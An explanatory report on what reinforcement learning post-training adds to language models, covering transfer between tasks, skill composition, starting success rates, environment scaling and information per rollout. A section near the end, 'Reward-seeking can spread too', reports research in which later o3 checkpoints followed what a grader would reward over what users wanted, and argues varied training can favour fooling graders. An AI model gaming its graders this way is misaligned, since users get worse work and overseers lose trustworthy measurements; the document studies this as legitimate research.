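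Continuing the first run unchanged caused programming scores to drop sharply. The researchers recovered by replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and restarting the optimiser, the program that applies the updates. They did this several times, whenever progress stalled or scores fell. They report average gains of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and scored nothing even on simple arithmetic. The trained model still made little progress on some of the harder kinds of puzzle.

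The ProRL developers argue that RL looks limited only in fields where the base model is already well trained, and can add much more elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. One of its authors, Mingjie Liu, had also worked on the NVIDIA report. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives the developers' argument some support.

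The effects of RL varied between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, in which neighbouring points must have different colours, RL raised the success rate at one attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, the base model and ProRL both solved every question, so RL had made the model reliable at questions it could already solve occasionally. On a task that involves counting legs, the success rate at one attempt was 28% for ProRL and 4% for the base model, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% of the questions and ProRL only 30%. On three other puzzles, including another version of graph colouring, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

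A base model that fails 1,024 times in a row might still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so even the 48 gains may not be strictly new. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so if "new" means that the probability was once exactly zero, no training, including RL, can create anything new. In practice, though, raising a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two gives users something they did not have before. It is therefore more useful to ask how low the starting success rate can be before RL stops working.

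Longer training can narrow the range of problems a model solves. Wu and colleagues trained a different 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with RL for 300 steps. On a set of olympiad problems, the number it had newly learned to solve fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number it could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61. A solution can disappear even if the grader never marks it wrong. Probabilities must add up to one, so when RL makes a common solution more likely, rarer ones become less likely unless the model samples them and earns a reward. ProRL used varied tasks and repeated resets to try to slow this narrowing, but its model still lost more questions than it gained.

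### Combining skills the model already has

Much office work involves combining familiar steps in new ways. A model that learned to combine skills could do many tasks it had never practised, even if RL taught it no new individual skill. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills, using artificial functions that transform a string of letters. They first taught a model what each function does, then used RL to train it to apply one function and feed the result into another.

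The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had not seen, and then chains of more than two functions, although RL had included no chains that long. The skill also helped on a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the text of the same data produced none of these results. However, Yuan and colleagues report in a blog post on the experiments that RL on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

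The same condition appears in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RL on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each, yet almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined so that the answer to one became an input to the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

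*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit when it applied RL to chains of three to five algebra problems. The model improved a great deal if its earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them it did not improve at all, even though it could solve each part. This seems to conflict with the string experiments, where RL itself taught the model to combine functions. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with short chains, which a model that knows both functions will sometimes get right by accident. Accidental successes on a chain of five would be much rarer, so most groups would have zero advantage.

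Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could solve games with more numbers than it had trained on and use arrangements of operations it had not seen. It mastered calculations that split evenly into two smaller ones before it mastered those with a long chain of dependent steps, and it remained unreliable on some chains.

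A model that gets better at combining skills through RL does not always solve more problems when given many attempts. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on four tests of composition. In one of them, SCAN, a model translates instructions such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions. On instructions that needed longer sequences than any in training, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 11.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Adding GRPO with an all-or-nothing grader raised this to 18.5%, and a grader that gave credit for correct parts raised it to 23.4%. But with ten attempts per instruction, the three models scored between 23.8% and 24.4%. RL had mostly made the model's first attempt more likely to be correct on instructions it could already solve within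 ten attempts.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the opposite result in an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pre-training. After RL with an all-or-nothing grader, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Together, these experiments suggest that RL can teach a model to combine skills when the training tasks require combinations and the first combinations are easy enough for it to find.

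### How low the starting chance can be

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the effect of the starting chance directly. They trained models to produce one exact sentence, a film quotation about a box of chocolates, because they could count how often each model produced it beforehand. The all-or-nothing grader gave credit only if the whole quotation appeared, with a deduction for extra words. The graded version used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

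$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the edit distance between the model's text and the quotation, and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two. An attempt that left off the last word would score about 0.94.

| Model | Chance before RL | After all-or-nothing RL | After graded RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
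| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the all-or-nothing grader, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, although its success rate rose twentyfold and might have kept rising in a longer run. A model with a 3.52% chance of success on each attempt succeeds at least once in about a quarter of its groups of eight attempts, while a model with a 0.48% chance does so in about one group in 26.

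These models differ in more than their starting chances, so the researchers also varied the starting chance within a single model. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on examples that included the quotation raised its chance to 14%, and RL with the same all-or-nothing grader then raised it to 98.7%. Fine-tuning the same model to avoid the quotation lowered its chance to zero, and RL then failed to raise it. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, had failed most completely, but it too succeeded once fine-tuning had raised its chance.

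The second experiment used a single problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The expression factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Another AI model graded the reasoning and gave credit for five milestones, from setting up a valid method (0.05) to subtracting the duplicate pair (0.25). Later milestones earned more credit so that the model would not stop at the easy early ones. The grader also deducted points for repetitive reasoning.

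Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before RL. All-or-nothing training raised this to 10.2%, and graded training to 92.2%. Some of the successful attempts combined partial steps into solutions different from the researchers' own. A version fine-tuned to avoid the correct answer still never gave it after graded training, but its average score rose to about 0.6, the most an attempt could earn without the correct final number. The model therefore seems to have learned nearly everything except the answer that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

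The two experiments show that the starting chance of success a model needs varies by task. A 3.5% chance was enough for the quotation, but on the AIME problem, training raised a 3.9% chance only to 10.2%. Graded rewards did nothing for Qwen3-8B and little for Qwen2-1.5B. They could even hinder a model that already had a good chance of success, because a near copy of the quotation earned almost as much as an exact one.

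Much of the dispute about RL fits this pattern. Yue and colleagues studied problems with all-or-nothing scores, and their base models could already solve most of them within a few hundred attempts. The models had little chance of solving the rest and earned no partial credit on them, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. In NVIDIA's ProRL training, mathematics problems also had all-or-nothing scores, but logic puzzles allowed partial credit, and most of the newly solved questions were outside mathematics. This comparison is only suggestive, because the puzzles were also less familiar to the base model. In the experiments on combining skills, training on short chains raised the chance of success on longer ones.

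The explanation leaves open why trained models so often lose solutions, and it comes from small experiments. Clay and colleagues used one quotation and one mathematics problem, and they tested each model on the item it was trained on. A model that solves one AIME problem 92% of the time may be no better than before at the other 14 on the exam. The milestone grader was also unusually good because the researchers built it for a single problem whose answer they knew, and few commercial tasks will justify that much work.

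A higher score after RL does not prove that the model learned anything from the grader. Clay and colleagues trained two models on a narrow set of 100 mathematics problems, scoring their answers at random. A Qwen model with a strong mathematical background improved on mathematics tests, apparently because the random rewards reinforced what it already tended to do, which was often right. OLMo 3, an open model without that background, fell from 86% to about 32% on school-level problems. To find out what its graders contribute, a laboratory therefore needs to compare them with random ones.

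### What RL can add to a commercial skill

A laboratory that wants RL to teach a new office skill first needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2–3%, close to the 3.5% that was enough for the quotation. A low starting pass rate could also explain why Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet model made no progress on real-estate exercises, although the researchers did not train it on those exercises directly.

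If the base model almost never succeeds, a few examples from a stronger model may be enough to get it started. Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Ordinary RL lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In the alternative method, the researchers had the model attempt each problem 256 times to find problems barely within its reach or just beyond it. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these, ran RL, and repeated the process twice. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. The new solutions came partly from the teacher, so a laboratory whose own model is the strongest available would have to get them from human experts, at much greater cost.

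Graders for commercial tasks may have an advantage over graders for mathematics because they can use a rubric to give partial credit, for example to a memo that identifies the right contract clause but misjudges its effect. This could let RL teach skills that it couldn't teach with an all-or-nothing grader. But the model may stop improving once it earns the easy points, or learn to appear to meet a criterion without meeting it.

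More attempts can partly make up for a low starting success rate. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time needs an average of 200 attempts to succeed once. At the $0.10 to $1 per rollout that Redwood Research assumed, that first success costs $20 to $200, which a laboratory might pay for a valuable task. If the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the first success costs $10,000 to $100,000, and better examples or a better grader would almost certainly be cheaper. Longer training also risks the narrowing that Wu and colleagues measured, especially on a small set of tasks.

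Even if RL only made existing abilities more reliable, it could still greatly extend the work a model can finish. In a job with 20 steps that must all be right, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the job from 12% to 82%. If the steps are ones that many jobs share, such as checking an edit or recovering from an error, greater reliability might also help with work the model never practised.

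## Whether skills learned on one kind of task carry over to others

Researchers can test whether a habit learned in Excel carries over to other work by training a model with RL on one kind of task and testing it on others before and after. Untrained skills improved in some of these experiments and got worse in others. Much of the disagreement comes from how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks and from what the model could already do when training began.

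### How far a skill has to travel

The shortest transfer is to new tasks in the same environment. A model trained on Excel gets unfamiliar Excel requests, but the program, the available actions and the style of grading stay the same. Transfer to a new environment of the same kind is further. The same model might have to use a sales database, which also runs on commands but has different menus and rules. Transfer to a different domain is the furthest, as when a model trained on spreadsheets has to solve a geometry problem or summarise a contract.

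Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used the same models to test how well skills carry over to similar and less similar tasks. They trained each Qwen2.5 model in one of five text-based environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, household chores and a grid world. Skills carried over very well within an environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

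Little carried over between environments. The same model gained 15 to 65 points in whichever environment it trained in, while its average score in the other four changed by between −3 and +7 points. Some individual scores fell much further than the averages. Training in the grid world raised the crafting score by almost 6 points but cut the shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. The five environments differ in subject but share a format, in which the model reads a description and chooses an action, so they are more alike than spreadsheet work and geometry are.

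### The transfer ratio and its flaws

A simple way to express such results is the transfer ratio:

$$T = \frac{\text{average gain on untrained tasks}}{\text{gain on trained tasks}}$$

Transfer can be measured by dividing the gain on an untrained kind of task by the gain on the trained kind. The gain on the trained kind should be measured on new tasks, so that memorised answers don't count. If RL on spreadsheet tasks adds 20 points on new spreadsheet tasks and 4 points on contract tasks, the ratio is 4/20 = 0.2. A ratio of zero means nothing carried over, and a negative ratio means the model got worse at the untrained kind.

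A high ratio can mean that the model improved little on the task it was trained on. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model had a ratio of 0.40 after training on search and 0.14 after training on crafting. Yet training on crafting raised its scores in the other environments slightly more, by 6.7 points, compared with 5.9 for search. The ratio for search is higher because the model gained only 15 points on search itself, versus 47 on crafting.

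The ratio is also misleading when the tests differ in difficulty, because a point is easier to gain on some tests than on others. Suppose that training triples a model's odds of success on every task. Its score would rise from 50% to 75% on a medium test, from 95% to 98.3% on an easy one, and from 1% to 2.9% on a very hard one. If the medium test is the trained one and the easy test is the untrained one, the ratio is 0.13 (3.3 points divided by 25). If the two are swapped, the ratio is 7.6, although the odds improved equally on both tests, so a ratio means little without the starting scores.

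### Losses in environments the model did not practise

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) investigated when training in one environment does the least damage to performance in others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text environment for 150 steps and tested it in the others, using four environments in all. In WebShop, the model looks for a product that matches a request. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in SciWorld, it carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory. In Sokoban, it solves a puzzle by pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck against a wall. The researchers ran every experiment with three random seeds and averaged each score over the last four saved versions of the model.

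The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had no room to fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The other had supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with Llama-generated attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. The table gives the results for the fine-tuned starting model, with changes in percentage points:

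| Training environment | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | – | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | – | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.9 | – | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −1.9 | −4.3 | – | −5.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | – |

All twelve scores on untrained tasks fell, and the transfer ratios lie between −0.10 and −0.16. The starting model with early WebShop practice scored lower in four of six comparisons and gained at most 1.5 points in the other two. Its WebShop score dropped from 34.4% to about 15% after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban, perhaps because the skill it learned in 20 steps of practice was easy to overwrite. Elsewhere the paper reports lower WebShop scores for the two models trained in ALFWorld, which would make their losses larger.

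Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains on tasks similarly far from the training tasks. They trained a different family of models and started from models with no special preparation. Practice in almost any text environment can help such a model, if only by teaching it to give commands in a valid form. Both of Liu and colleagues' starting models had already had some of that practice.

### What made the losses smaller

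Models trained in SciWorld and Sokoban kept more of their other skills than models trained in WebShop and ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the environments that went with this difference. They measured how much information each state contained by the average number of characters in its description, and how much planning the tasks demanded by the average number of steps per attempt. Sokoban had long descriptions (3,114 characters) and long attempts (44.0 steps), and SciWorld was close behind on both. WebShop had long descriptions but short attempts (33.9 steps), while ALFWorld had long attempts but short descriptions (1,572 characters).

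The more realistic training task did not transfer better to SciWorld. SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's household chores but take place in a laboratory. Yet the model trained on ALFWorld scored 10.0% in SciWorld, while the model trained on the box-pushing puzzle scored 13.0%. Both did worse than the model before RL, which scored 18.0%.

A simpler explanation is that ALFWorld training changed the model more, since it produced by far the largest gain. The loss elsewhere per point gained was about the same for ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training the model in Sokoban for 300 steps, which raised its score there by 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere was then 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points lost after ALFWorld training. But the SciWorld score had dropped to 9.7%, so training in Sokoban no longer had an advantage on the laboratory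 tasks. The evidence on planning is also limited, because it comes from only four environments, three of which differ by just two steps. Failed attempts count as 50 steps, so the measure partly reflects how often the model fails.

The evidence on information is stronger because the researchers changed it directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the descriptions, such as a monitor in a kitchen showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. For the fine-tuned model trained in WebShop, this raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0% to 25.8%, above its level before RL. Scores on most of the other untrained tasks also improved, but 14 of the 15 remained below their starting points. Learning to ignore irrelevant text seems to carry over to other tasks, but not enough to cancel the losses.

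Written reasoning also helped preserve other skills. After training in ALFWorld, a fine-tuned model that trained with step-by-step reasoning scored 30.5% in WebShop, while one that trained without it scored 1.0%. Their ALFWorld scores differed much less. The earlier fine-tuning also helped preserve skills, but only in the environments it had included. After WebShop training, the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the model without fine-tuning stayed at about 12.5%.

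### Gains from training on mathematics and code

Experiments on mathematics and code have given more favourable results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, once with RL and once with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. They tested both versions on mathematics, other reasoning tasks, such as science and programming, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

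| Average score | Before | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The transfer ratio for RL is 0.80 for other reasoning tasks and 0.29 for tasks that need little reasoning. Fine-tuning also helped with other reasoning but badly damaged the remaining skills. The paper lists 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0%.

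Most of the gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which RL raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4% and fine-tuning raised it slightly more. Such a large gain from such a low start, with both methods, suggests that the base model had trouble with the form of the questions as well as the planning. Without ACPBench, the average gain is 9.5 points and the ratio falls to 0.37.

Huan and colleagues use a ratio of their own, the Transferability Index, which first divides each gain by the starting score, so low starting scores have even more influence. Another fine-tuned version also did very well on ACPBench but improved little at mathematics. Its index for other reasoning was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the RL version, even though the RL version did better on every test in that group except ACPBench.

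Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that transfer depends on the domain being tested. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains and tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the models were trained on a different domain. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables improved much less unless the models were trained on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training covers mathematics, code and science so thoroughly that almost any RL can bring out what the model has already learned.

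Even direct training on tables, the domain closest to spreadsheet work, may not carry over well to other kinds of table question. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a much larger mixture of all six domains, with table questions from two collections. On one of these, HiTab, it scored 74.2%, while two models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 50.4% and 54.1%. On FinQA, a test about tables in financial reports that was not in the mixture, it scored 34.7%, slightly below the mathematics models' 35.1% and 37.6%. The training apparently improved the model's performance on the kind of table question it practised, but not on tables in general.

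Harder training problems can also reduce transfer. Training on difficult mathematics instead of a mixture of easy and hard problems raised scores on one mathematics competition by 6.3 points but lowered them by 9.2 points on HumanEval, a test of basic programming. Laboratories that choose difficult tasks to keep their models learning may therefore be making their models' skills less broad.

*SWE-RL* (2025) is closer to commercial training. It trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps solely to fix reported problems in real software. When given the right files, the model repaired 34.8% of the problems in a standard test, up from 5.4%. Its accuracy rose by 11 points at predicting a program's inputs and 14 points at predicting its outputs, but it did not improve at writing code with unfamiliar libraries. Its score on a general-knowledge exam rose by 0.3 points.

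The MATH score rose by 10.5 points, from 63.2% to 73.7%, mostly because the original model often gave its answer in the wrong format. When the graders accepted either format, the gain was 2.8 points. Following the required format is a useful skill, but learning it doesn't make a model better at mathematics. The repair score has the same weakness, since only 12.2% of the original model's edits were in the required format, compared with 95.6% after RL.

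### Preserved ability and new ability

Some of these results show that RL left other skills intact, and others show that it improved them. Preserving skills is valuable to a company that sells one model for many purposes, because the company can then add a new product skill without making the model worse at other tasks. But only improvement in other skills would make the model more generally capable through transfer. Studies that compare RL with supervised fine-tuning can make preservation look like improvement, because RL scores better whenever fine-tuning damages other skills, even if RL only leaves them intact.

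Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two base models on the same mathematics data, using RL and fine-tuning separately. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after fine-tuning. The 46-point gap between the two methods arose because fine-tuning sharply lowered the model's score, while RL left it almost unchanged.

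Their other model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 20.1% to 50.5% on the same test after RL. Each question has five options, so its starting score was about what guessing would give. A base model with normal knowledge of the world should do better than that, so the gain may not be new ability. Before RL, the model may have lacked a reliable way to turn what it knew into an answer.

Shi and colleagues also trained a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features, or recurring patterns. Fine-tuning quickly created many specialised features, while RL made smaller and more gradual changes and kept most of the original ones. They then collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and picked out the features that were more active in the RL model across all the tasks. Switching these features off made the RL model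 generalise worse, and strengthening them in the base model improved its performance, even on tasks that were not used to choose them. If strengthening existing features is enough to improve the base model, part of the transfer must consist of using abilities it already had, which fits the evidence that RL mainly makes models more reliable.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, found that training on a commercial task preserved other skills. They trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, to build small interactive web applications from written requests. RL raised its pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of this skill, from 26.9% to 41.3%. Scores on five tests of other skills also rose slightly, by 2.2 points each on editing code and reasoning about long documents, 1.8 on reliable knowledge, 1.7 on following instructions and 0.3 on competition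 mathematics. The average gain on these five tests was 1.6 points, a ratio of 0.11 to the gain on MiniAppBench.

The baseline for these changes is the model after supervised fine-tuning on web applications. If that fine-tuning had lowered the model's long-document score by two points, RL would only have restored them. The paper gives no scores for the original model on these five tests. Its results therefore support the claim that application-focused RL did no further harm, but not the claim that the finished model was more capable than the original outside web applications.

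### Training on office work and testing elsewhere

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes training GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, in a simulation of a computer parts shop's customer support department. The simulation, called CoreCraft, has more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranties and support tickets, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. The model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and another model graded the results against rubrics written by experts.

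| Test | Before | After | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CoreCraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | – |
| Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% | 0.65 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 0.60 |
| Calling several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 0.40 |

The test with the lowest ratio had only 9 points left to gain, and the model gained half of them. Toolathlon is the most informative test because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The model solved 19 of its 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It also took more steps per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9, which may mean it was checking its work more often.

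These ratios are much higher than those from the games and household simulators. One likely reason is that the tests all involve looking up records and calling software tools, as CoreCraft does, so they measure transfer to new environments of the same kind. Mehta and colleagues reported no scores in mathematics, writing or any other distant domain. They work for Surge AI, which makes CoreCraft, and credit the transfer to the environment's realism and expert rubrics. However, they did not train on a cheaper or less realistic version for comparison. Liu and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that realism matters most.

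Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AgentMercury*, tested whether office training carries over to less similar tasks. They used AI to generate 4,783 simulated businesses in 14 industries, each with its own software services, records and rules. A rule might require a record in one service after an event in another, and the model had to create that record because the software did not do so automatically. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on 43,300 tasks in these businesses.

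The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 12.3% to 15.7% on a separate test of enterprise work, from 45.9% to 56.0% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics exam, and from 36.6% to 44.0% on a programming test. Its mathematics gain was 3.0 times its enterprise gain. For the larger model, with 35 billion parameters, the ratio was 0.27, because it had already scored 91.0% on the AIME and had little room to improve. Neither figure is a proper transfer ratio, because the enterprise test used environments the model had not trained in.

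The 10-point gain in mathematics from training on simulated business tasks could have several causes. Long tasks with many rules may teach a model to keep track of conditions and check its steps, which would help with mathematics too. But during training the model also became much less likely to run out of space before finishing an answer, and this alone could raise its scores on long problems. Some of the gain might also have appeared with random rewards, as it did for one of Clay and colleagues' Qwen models. Repeating the business training with random rewards would show how much of the gain came from the business tasks.

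### Whether breadth produces generalisation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects transfer to improve as laboratories train on a wider range of tasks. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared RL with the early years of pre-training. The first GPT model learned from a narrow selection of text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from pages across the web and began to manage tasks it hadn't been trained to do. Amodei sees RL following the same path, from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, a laboratory adds a spreadsheet environment to increase variety, just as it once added more web pages, and doesn't need to cover every skill customers want.

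If he is right, training in more environments should raise scores in environments the model has never seen, even when the amount of training stays the same. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to this. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task separately, and fitted each set of results to

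$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

Here $L$ is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so lower is better. $D$ is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, $K$ is a constant, and $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no increase in $D$ removes. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means faster improvement. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore cuts the removable loss by about 25%, doubling the tasks by 16%, and doubling the attempts by 7%. The order was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, algorithm and domain.

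In these experiments, the researchers counted an environment as new if its tools, rules or grader differed. Outside mathematics and code, they could separate the effect of these changes from that of a new "world", meaning a different website, application or code repository. New worlds helped more, with an exponent of 0.44 compared with 0.28 for new rules and tools. With few environments, adding tasks barely helped. Adding tasks to an existing copy of Excel is cheap, but a laboratory that wants skills to carry over should probably spend more on additional programs.

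Several smaller studies also found that variety helps. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on growing collections of automatically graded puzzles and problems, and reports that larger collections consistently raised scores in 50 environments kept out of training. Even a single environment could generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of environments from none to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, though the gains slowed after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports slowing gains, but its last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before, so a smaller gain was to be expected.

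Nearly all of these tests measure transfer across a moderate distance, from some tool-using environments to others, and some of He and colleagues' web tests used new tasks on familiar sites. One result concerns more distant transfer, from coding to mathematics. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds. The more varied set gave better results in mathematics, which neither set contained. However, Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics is one of the domains that improve easily with training on other domains.

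The cost of environments also weakens the comparison with pre-training. With an exponent of 0.41, halving the removable loss takes about 5.4 times as many environments, and cutting it to a quarter takes about 29 times as many. Web pages cost almost nothing to add, while even a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000. Generated environments like Jeong and Yoon's could greatly reduce this cost, if training in them works as well as training in hand-built ones. The evidence so far supports Amodei's argument when the new work resembles the training, such as operating one more business program, but the argument is largely untested for other kinds of work.

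### Reward-seeking can spread too

Along with useful skills, a model can carry from one task to another a habit of working out what a grader will reward and providing that, whatever the user asked for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one RL run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions saved later in the run followed the grader more often.

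Greater variety in training may strengthen this tendency. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, models mathematically why some traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, and seeking reward is one of them. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 1,000 tasks spread evenly over 100 environments. A trick that fools the grader in one environment can earn rewards on only 10 tasks, but guessing what graders check can earn them on all 1,000, as can checking one's own work. The variety that Amodei relies on to produce general skills would therefore encourage both habits, and which one becomes dominant depends on how often the graders can be fooled.

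Transfer is harder to measure because the tests, like the training tasks, have graders. A model that has become better at guessing what graders check may score higher on an unfamiliar office test without doing the work any better, and the gain would be counted as skill in the transfer ratio. To tell the two apart, a researcher could have experts use the finished spreadsheets and reports, then compare the experts' judgements with the automatic scores. If the scores rose but the experts saw no improvement, the model had carried over its skill at guessing what graders check.

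## How much improvement additional reinforcement learning compute buys

A laboratory that already has environments can use more compute on them by running more or longer attempts, or more rounds of training. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued that this extra compute yields surprisingly little improvement, and that the gains that RL could deliver with little additional compute had nearly run out. He based this partly on how little a model can learn from each attempt and partly on a few charts that AI companies had published.

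### How much a model can learn from one rollout

In pre-training, the model predicts each token and then receives the correct one. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Each token therefore provides at most about 16 bits, and usually less, because text is partly predictable. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

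In RL with an all-or-nothing grader, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it passed. If it passes with probability $p$, the result carries an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50%. At 2.5%, about the lowest rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees found acceptable, a result carries only 0.17 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure reveals little.

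Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical rollout for models like o1 and a million for long programming jobs. At a 50% pass rate, the shorter rollout gives at most 0.0001 bits per token and the longer one 0.000001. Pre-training gives 3 bits per token, which is 30,000 times as much as the shorter rollout and three million times as much as the longer one.

These figures are upper limits, as Ord stresses, and a model may learn much less. Some bits also matter more than others. For example, whether a customer's spreadsheet was correct matters far more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Partial credit raises the limit a little, since a rubric with 20 yes-or-no criteria can supply up to 20 bits per rollout. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, but someone must first train the expert model that acts as the teacher.

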